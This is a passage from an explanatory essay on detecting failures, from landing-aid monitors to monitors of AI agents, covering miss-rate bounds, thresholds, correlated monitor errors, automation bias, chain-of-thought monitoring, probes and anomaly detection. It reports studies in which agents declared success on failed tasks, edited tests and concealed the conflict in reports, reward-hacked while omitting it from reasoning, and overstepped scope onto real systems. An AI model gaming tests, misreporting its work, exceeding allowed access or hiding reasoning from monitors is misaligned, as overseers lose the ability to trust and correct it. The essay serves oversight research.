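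With false alarms limited to about 5 per cent of healthy answers, the probes gave their first alarm before most of the loops they caught in two of the three models. The median alarm in those two models came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. In the third model, most alarms came after the loop had begun. It is best to detect a failure before it happens, but these results suggest that a method that gives early warning in one model may not do so in another.

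### Showing that a detector works

A detector's miss rate must be measured by testing it on failures. Even if it catches all *n* test failures, its true miss rate may still be above zero. A detector with miss rate *p* catches all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate.

| Failures tested, all caught | Miss rate could still be up to |
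|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A detector that misses 1 per cent of failures would pass 300 tests without a miss about one time in 20. If it misses one failure in *n* tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 per cent for 300 tests.

The same bound applies to false alarms. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one good action in 100,000, testers need 300,000 good actions without a false alarm. The system in the earlier example produces that many in under eight hours. But at ten failures a day, collecting 3,000 real ones would take 300 days, even if somebody found them all, so testers mostly have to create failures themselves.

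A bound on a detector's miss rate, calculated from tests, holds only if the test failures are a fair sample of the real ones. Three thousand pictures of the same motorway in slightly different rain are closer to one independent test than to 3,000. Axelsson reports that in a large American military evaluation of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates did not rise similarly, but Axelsson suspects that this was because the testers had changed only the attacks and not the ordinary traffic.

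Ordinary operation varies too, which can cause false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes monitors for the training of a small language model. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on healthy training runs and tested them on another healthy run that they had left out. The monitor raised a false alarm in all three such tests, although the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations wide. The healthy runs differed more from one another than any of them varied from step to step. Even three passes would have shown only that the false-alarm rate was below 63 per cent.

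*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the system or its surroundings change, a guarantee based on the old conditions may have to be suspended and rebuilt. For example, an airline that starts flying to airports with a different kind of lighting would need to test its monitor again.

### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose this threshold. One is to catch as many failures as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms. The other is to assign values to catches and false alarms and choose the threshold that best balances them.

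The number of alarms a detector can raise is often limited by how many cases staff can review. If they can examine 100 cases a day out of a million, the threshold has to be high enough to flag only about 100. Some detectors cannot meet such a limit at any useful threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that if 2 per cent of harmless cases receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will also flag that 2 per cent. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, De Negri and colleagues suggest setting a target miss rate instead and accepting the false alarms that result.

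Weighing costs shows why no threshold is right in general. Suppose the detector for the million daily actions has three settings and each alarm costs £5 to review:

| Setting | Bad actions caught, of 10 | False alarms | Daily cost if a miss costs £1,000 | If a miss costs £10,000 | If a miss costs £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 10 | **£5,075** | £50,075 | £500,075 |
| Middle | 9 | 1,000 | £6,045 | **£15,045** | £105,045 |
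| Loose | 9.9 | 10,000 | £50,150 | £51,050 | **£60,050** |

The detector is the same in every column, but its best setting changes as the cost of a miss rises. For a single decision, the rule is to act when the probability of a failure exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* is the cost of a miss. If an abandoned landing costs £5,000 and a crash costs £100 million, the crew should climb away whenever the chance that the runway is false exceeds about one in 20,000.

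Crews who followed this rule literally would abandon landings for alarms that are nearly always false, and they would soon stop doing so. The estimated harm of a false alarm has to include its effect on how people respond to the next one. That effect is hard to estimate, but leaving it out treats it as zero, which makes the threshold too low. A second, independent check before the alarm reaches the crew can help if there is time for it. Uber's one-second suppression period was a check of this kind, but the system did not have time for it.

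A monitor can also keep to its false-alarm budget on average but exceed it badly in one group of cases, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out. A landing monitor that rejects 1 per cent of good approaches overall might reject hardly any at most airports and nearly all of them at one with an unusual runway. Pilots who fly there every day would learn to ignore it.

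## Who should do the detecting: the system, a separate monitor or a person

The landing aid, a separate monitor and the pilot can each detect a false runway, but they use different evidence and fail in different ways. Pilots who have learned to ignore the monitor can still check by eye, and the landing aid can also check itself.

| Detector | What it can observe | Speed | Failures it shares with the system |
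|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | Its own internal state, including numbers that never reach the output | Fastest | Nearly all, because one fault can both cause the wrong output and disable the check |
| A separate monitor | Inputs and outputs, plus any sensors or records of its own | Milliseconds to seconds | Those with a common cause, such as a shared sensor, specification or set of training data |
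| A person | The display, the surroundings and the purpose of the work | Seconds to minutes | Few technical ones, but the system's output can sway the person's judgement |

For a system that can do serious harm, a separate monitor with its own source of information should do most of the detecting. Checks by the system itself and by people are useful additions, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on either alone.

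### The system's own checks

Many computers run *built-in self-tests*. For example, between two camera images, the landing aid could run its network on a stored picture of a runway in a known position and raise an alarm if the answer was wrong. This would soon reveal a corrupted network, but not the gap in the training on wet roads unless one of the stored pictures showed a wet road.

A self-test also depends on the parts it tests. If the processor stops, so does the test, and memory damage can alter the stored answer along with the network. Wu's flight computers had their lowest coverage when a single unit monitored itself.

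Confidence estimates have a similar weakness. The network computes its score for "runway" from internal values that an outside monitor may not have, but the gap in training that causes it to classify a motorway as a runway also raises that score.

Language models can describe their own mistakes, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave 361 tasks to an AI agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent could end a task by declaring success or failure. It did not fully complete 71 tasks, but declared success on 64 of them. It never declared failure in about 9,100 calls to the model.

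The agent's working notes often contained signs of trouble. In one run, it wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" but still claimed success at the end. A separate monitor used such signs, along with measures of effort and changes on the screen. It caught 42 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 6.6 per cent of successful runs. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

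Agents also leave rule-breaking out of their reports. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that passing every test was the condition for acceptance. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to pass the contradictory one.

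The agents cheated in 467 of 840 episodes. Two AI models judged the agents' reasoning and reports, and Ozer and Nti counted only the judgements on which the two judges agreed. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the seven models tested. The agents noted the conflict in their reasoning in 97 per cent of the cheating episodes, but explained it clearly in only 30 per cent of the reports.

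| Model | Episodes with cheating, of 120 | Report explained the conflict clearly | Reasoning noted the conflict, report hid or omitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

Many of the other reports described the special treatment in neutral terms, such as a "compatibility value", without stating that it broke the specification. Models differ so much that a deployer cannot assume one model's reports are as reliable as another's. When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions that gave the specification priority and allowed the agent to report a conflict, no model cheated in 280 further episodes.

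Asking models about their habits cannot replace such tests. According to *AgentHabit* (2026), when asked how they usually correct a mistake, models chose explicit admission in 96 per cent of answers, but they explicitly admitted the mistake in only 23 per cent of observed cases.

Training can make self-reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers and then writes a separate report on whether the answer followed the instructions. The reward for this "confession" depended only on its honesty, and an admission never lowered the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases.

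That figure appears to be a share of all cases, so the miss rate among actual violations would be higher. If the model broke its instructions in half the cases, the confessions would have missed 8.8 per cent of the violations. OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model did not recognise. Honesty training cannot make a model report a mistake it does not recognise, and the landing aid's error was of that kind.

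Models are also worse at correcting an error in their own text than the same error in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89 per cent, which suggests that the models could correct their own errors but seldom did so unprompted. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models also rated actions as safer and more correct when they had just produced them.

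Asking for the check separately from the work therefore helps. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of insecure code they had written, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. The set contained no secure code, so the experiment does not show how often the models would have raised a false alarm. The desktop agent also did better when the same model checked before each task whether it was feasible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

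A model's internal state can contain evidence that its answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept into a model's processing of earlier text and asked the model whether anything had happened. The model usually answered no, although its internal layers carried a clear signal of the insertion. When the researchers supplied a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In a similar experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the best models detected an inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time.

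An admission of failure is usually worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that all is well.

### Independence and common causes

A separate monitor is useful only if it still works when the system fails. Two failures are *independent* if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause makes several components fail. The cause could be fog that blinds two cameras, or an error in a specification that two teams follow.

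Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of false runways. Out of 1,000 false runways, the first misses 100. If the monitors' misses are independent, the second catches 90 of those 100, so the pair misses 10, or 1 per cent. If both monitors miss the same 100, the pair still misses 10 per cent.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that both accept a false claim, and it applies equally to two monitors that both miss a failure. If the monitors have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then:

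share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

When both miss rates are 10 per cent, this comes to 1 per cent plus *ρ* times 9 per cent:

| Correlation between the misses | Missed by both monitors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of failures that get through.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

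Some engineers hoped to achieve independence by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

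Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so the students' local teaching does not explain them. Some students made the same geometry mistake. Their programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot one of the two cases.

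Algirdas Avižienis, whose later taxonomy supplied the definitions of fault, error and failure, and several of his former students objected that the programming process had been casual, that 200 tests were too few, and that such a small problem left little room for diverse solutions. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which only screened programs for the experiment. They also found no evidence that the critics' latest experiment had tested for independence. A NASA-led study had tested for it, using 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

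They also claimed less than the critics implied. They rejected the assumption that programs fail independently for one problem, and never claimed that multiple versions are useless. In their data, a single program failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, and a group of three deciding by majority vote failed on 0.004 per cent. The groups were therefore about 17 times more reliable, but would have been several hundred times more reliable if the programs had failed independently.

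AI coding agents now make it easy to produce many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

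Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all failures by individual programs, though Ron and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence that the method is useful. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed, on an average of about 416 inputs each. None failed on more than 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on close to that many. This suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes and left the shared ones.

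### One AI model checking another

Developers often use one language model to check another's work, but recent measurements show that models share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On average, the correlation between any two models' errors was 0.39.

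Kohli uses the average correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, to calculate how many independent judges a panel of *n* is equivalent to. The formula is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 per cent of the time. The people disagreed with one another on many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 independent votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses.

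Using models from different developers only partly solves the problem of correlated errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a lower correlation leads to fewer shared mistakes, using classifiers that judged whether a claim was true from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The individual error rates mattered more, so replacing a weak checker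 with a more accurate one may help more than replacing it with an unrelated one.

However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A better checker therefore misses fewer errors, but a larger share of those it still misses may be ones the other model misses too.

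*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents. One review by the model that had written the programs and documents and one by a different model together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent. But combining the two models did not work significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Song also could not verify some of the records.

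Giving the monitor different information makes it more reliably independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer without an external specification can only check code against itself. A second runway network from another supplier might likewise mistake the same motorway for a runway if it used the same camera image. A program that compares the aircraft's satellite position with a database of airfields cannot make that mistake, because it never uses the image. It can make other errors, such as rejecting a new runway, but these are largely unrelated to how a road looks in the rain.

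### Why people miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Their training had taught them to rate most mammograms correctly, but they often followed the wrong suggestion anyway.

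People may also fail to notice that a system is getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

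The participants' own accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5 per cent did so when asked directly about changes. Half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, a method meant to keep them thinking independently. Their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they changed many of these for the worse after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

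People who watch for rare events over long periods detect fewer of them over time, a decline that psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. A more reliable system can make the decline worse, because the person has less to do and less reason to expect a failure. The operator of the Uber test car was supposed to be watching the road but was looking towards her phone before the crash.

Reviewing an AI agent's work afterwards takes less sustained attention, but people still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on how people check the work of an agent that uses a computer. An improved display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old display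 that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are small, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, whose generic checks left them confident while they missed silent defects.

Requiring a person to approve every action can make the checks less careful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and how reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation.

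### Why people should still be involved

People can recognise a harm that no rule mentions. A pilot who sees lorries driving along the "runway" knows at once that something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can list all the possible actions and failures of AI agents in advance, because the agents are flexible by design. In the Cruise collision, the company's contractors seem to have recognised the dragging that the car's collision software missed.

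People also know what they want from the work, including things they have never written down. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed their idea of a correct result as they watched the agent. A monitor with a fixed specification could not have adjusted to those changes.

The experiments show that people catch some errors, even in poor conditions. In the heart-sound study, participants judged 58 per cent of the last ten recordings correctly, although the AI was wrong on all of them. People working without the AI did better.

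A person can detect more when they have evidence from outside the system, enough time to examine it, and few enough alarms to take each one seriously. For a pilot using the landing aid, the view from the cockpit window provides independent evidence, which the aid's own display cannot. Warnings about AI error may also help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 per cent of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of those who received no warning.

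People who are not watching a live display can also do some of the detecting. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers may be better able than a busy physician to find malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients. A physician may see nothing odd in five normal heart sounds in a row, but a hospital can see that the share of abnormal results has halved since an update.

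### Who monitors the monitor

A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong, so engineers need a way to detect the monitor's own failures.

Operators can test the monitor periodically by deliberately inserting a fault. While the aircraft is on the ground, a technician could feed the landing aid a recorded approach to a motorway and check that the warning appears in the cockpit. The test should cover the whole path from the input to the alarm, because even a perfect detection program is useless if the warning light is broken.

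Testing a monitor more often reduces the number of failures it misses. Suppose the monitor breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average, and only a test reveals it. If technicians test it every 1,000 hours, a breakdown lasts about 500 hours before anyone finds it, so the monitor is broken 5 per cent of the time. Even if it misses only 1 per cent of false runways when it is working, it misses about 6 per cent overall. Testing every 10 hours would reduce the time it is broken to 0.05 per cent and the overall miss rate to just over 1 per cent.

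Airlines can test crews similarly by putting false runways into simulator sessions. Crews who expect a test will probably be more alert than on an ordinary flight, so the results are likely to overstate their usual performance.

Between tests, the monitor can send a regular signal, called a *heartbeat*, to a separate receiver that raises an alarm if the signal stops. The monitor should send each heartbeat only if it has completed its latest check. Otherwise, one part of the program could keep sending heartbeats after the part that compares runways with the database has hung.

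The system can also default to its safe state when the monitor fails. The autopilot would use the landing aid only while it kept receiving an "all clear" from the monitor, so if the monitor failed, the aid would disconnect even if nobody noticed the failure. Knight and Leveson describe a related arrangement on Swedish railways in the Gothenburg area, where two programs controlled the signals and any disagreement between them turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected the system after a set delay. This was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures to continue the flight and land safely.

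The default interrupts operation every time the monitor breaks down, and it works only if the chosen state is safe. Shutting down was not a safe state for Ariane 5's navigation units. For the landing aid, the default should be to withdraw the runway position and warn the crew, while the rest of the aircraft keeps working.

The heartbeat receiver can fail too, and so can anything that checks it. But each layer can be simpler than the one it monitors. The landing aid needs a neural network, its monitor needs a database and some arithmetic, and the receiver needs only a timer, which engineers can test fully before every flight.

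## Detecting unintended behaviour in general-purpose models and AI agents

The landing aid has one job, so a database and some arithmetic are enough to check its answer. A general-purpose language model may translate a contract and then look for a bug in a program, and no database holds the right answers to every request. Developers also use these models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent's mistake can therefore change files or affect other people's computers before anyone reads its answer.

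### A code of conduct as the specification

The specification of a general-purpose model or AI agent has two main parts. The first is a code of conduct that the developer writes and trains the model to follow. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's, for its Claude models, is called a constitution. The second is the user's request, which may be a single sentence typed just before the work starts.

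Suppose the landing aid's manufacturer tells an agent to clear the failed checks in its airfield database before the evening release. Twelve runways have failed because their coordinates are slightly wrong. The agent can clear the checks by looking up the right coordinates or by deleting the runways. The request does not rule out deletion, and no code of conduct mentions runways. A checker would have to decide that some general clause, such as one about doing what the user really wants, forbids deleting them. If the checker allowed the deletion, the landing aid's monitor would raise false alarms at twelve airfields.

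Because this comparison takes judgement, developers often give it to another language model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write consulting proposals and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade each one from 1 to 7 on eight ethical dimensions taken from Anthropic's constitution. Such scores depend on how the grader interprets the ethical code, and a grader from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it grades.

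The checker also has to allow for variation in an agent's behaviour. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request can have many acceptable answers. An agent may also pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, although nobody has changed anything, so developers can't easily tell a defect from random variation.

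Developers use different terms from the engineers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from *misalignment*. According to the definition quoted in thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution. Thezvi reads this as excluding honest mistakes, so an agent that carelessly deleted the runways would show unintended behaviour but not misalignment. A model could also be misaligned while behaving faultlessly, and a monitor that observed only its behaviour would not detect the misalignment.

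### Ordinary steps that add up to harm

Suppose the same agent is investigating a failed test. It reads a configuration file that happens to contain a password. It copies the program's log, which repeats the configuration, into a report. Then it posts the report on a public page where an outside supplier will look for it. Together, these steps publish the password, but a monitor that judged them one at a time would pass all three because each one is routine for an agent.

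A runtime monitor could enforce the rule that an agent posts nothing in public after reading a secret, but this would also block harmless posts for the rest of the session.

The alternative is to judge the whole *trajectory*, the record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury argue that many failures are visible only in the full trajectory. An agent that misunderstands the request in its first step may continue for dozens more without obvious trouble, and unlike an ordinary program, it often produces no error message where it goes wrong. Trajectories are hard to check because they are long. According to Huo and colleagues, an agent fixing a software problem often takes more than 40 steps, and the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure.

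Commercial tools already record agents' trajectories, but developers seldom turn what they find there into automatic checks. In open-source agent projects, only 7 to 8 per cent of tests concern security, speed, resilience or other qualities beyond basic function. Developers also have no accepted measure of how much of an agent's possible behaviour a set of tests covers.

### Actions and tool calls

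An agent's tool calls are the most dependable evidence of what it did. Each call passes through software that the developer controls, so the log does not rely on the agent's own account. A monitor can apply fixed rules to the calls, such as a ban on deleting files outside a certain folder. It can also use a language model to check whether the calls fit the user's request.

An agent's tool calls can look correct even when its environment is set up wrongly. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The tests required hacking, so a monitor that compared the commands with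 the request might have missed the problem. These runs differed from the intended tests in the target's address, and a simple program can recognise a public internet address. Like the airfield database, this check is crude but uses evidence from outside the model.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. An address check would not have been enough to detect these actions, because some internet use was allowed. The monitor would also have needed information about which uses the testers intended.

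Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both cases to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR (2026) rates incidents of this kind separately for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and for deceptiveness. The distinction matters for detection because an agent that overreaches openly leaves clear evidence in its log.

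### False alarms from agent monitors

Monitors that judge whole trajectories raise many false alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test set. In each combination, between 39.4 and 57.9 per cent of the alarms flagged safe behaviour.

These figures are false alarms as a share of all alarms, not of safe runs, so they do not show how often a monitor interrupts an agent that is working properly. They come from test sets, and the share would be higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are much rarer. Even on these test sets, the range includes the point at which, according to Axelsson's reading of older research, most operators lose faith in an alarm.

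Yan and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to caution. Whether a step is safe often depends on the task and on what came before, so designers set their monitors to flag borderline cases. Raising the threshold would not help much, because false and genuine alarms were mixed together across the whole range of scores the monitors gave.

Yan and colleagues trained a second program to sort the monitor's alarms for human reviewers, with those most likely to be false first. Examples of safe behaviour are easy to collect from runs that raised no alarm, but these differ from the safe runs the program has to find, which the monitor wrongly flagged. Their method adjusts for this difference. When reviewers had time for only 5 per cent of the alarms, it found a third more false ones than the best existing method. A team with little time would probably prefer to see the genuine alarms first.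 It could review the list in reverse order, though the study's main scores measure how well the program finds false alarms.

### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor can read this reasoning, which can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not. If an agent deletes the records of twelve runways, its reasoning might show that it found the runways had closed, or that it chose deletion as the quickest way to make the checks pass.

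In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much better a monitor detects misbehaviour when it sees a model's reasoning as well as its actions. They used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking by a more capable model in training on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60 per cent of cases when it saw only the actions and 95 per cent when it also saw the reasoning. The weaker model could supervise the stronger one here because the stronger one often wrote in plain words what it was about to do.

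Models do not always write down what influenced them. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so an honest account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn extra reward by exploiting a known flaw in the scoring. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

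The two studies are compatible. A programming task takes many steps, and a model that works through them in writing can hardly avoid revealing its plan. Using a hint takes no working out, so the model can do it without mentioning the hint. Written reasoning is therefore most informative about behaviour that takes planning, which includes many of the worst things an agent could do, and is a poor guide to simple biases. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model in training for reasoning that revealed misbehaviour made the reasoning less informative, while much of the misbehaviour continued.

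### Internal activations

A probe uses a model's activations rather than relying on what the model writes. To build one, researchers record the activations while the model produces two kinds of text, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a simple formula that separates the two sets of activations. The formula can then score new text with almost no extra computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

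In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty in a Llama model, then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. At that rate, a service with a billion users would flag a great many ordinary conversations, and the probe was trained on examples of deception that people had made up.

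### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to detect such behaviour without examples, by checking whether an output had unusual internal causes. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in California, set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

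The Center's standard example is a vault that contains a diamond and a camera. An AI system operates the vault and predicts what the camera will show. In every training example, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. One day the system predicts that the camera will show the diamond because somebody has put a picture of it in front of the lens. The prediction is the same and may even be correct, but the reason for it has changed. The proposed detector works as follows:

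1. Researchers collect examples in which they trust the output.
2. They find an explanation of why the model's internal workings produce that output on those examples.
3. For each new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the output.
4. If it does not, the detector raises an alarm.

This differs from out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether the input is unusual. A landing aid might encounter a runway with an unusually pale surface and still recognise it by its threshold markings, as it always does. The input is unfamiliar, but the aid recognises the runway in the usual way, so the detector should not raise an alarm. The detector should raise an alarm if the aid reported a runway because of the glare of street lamps.

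Nobody can yet write the explanation in step 2 for a large model, so experimenters use a statistical description of the activations on trusted examples and measure how far a new case departs from it. Most have tested this on "quirky" models, which researchers train to answer correctly in one context and make systematic mistakes in another, such as whenever the name Bob appears in the question. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) flagged the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

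Later results were less consistent. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many internal features and scoring methods in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors separated the two contexts very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers thought the method might suit low-stakes uses but would need better detectors and tests before high-stakes use. The statistical version is also subject to the limits that Fang and colleagues proved for learning what is unfamiliar, because it too learns only from familiar cases. The original proposal might avoid those limits, but only if somebody can supply the explanation.

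### Patterns across many runs

A developer can see some problems only by comparing many runs. An agent that posts a log publicly may have a good reason. If 300 agents at different companies do so in the week after an update, the update probably changed their behaviour.

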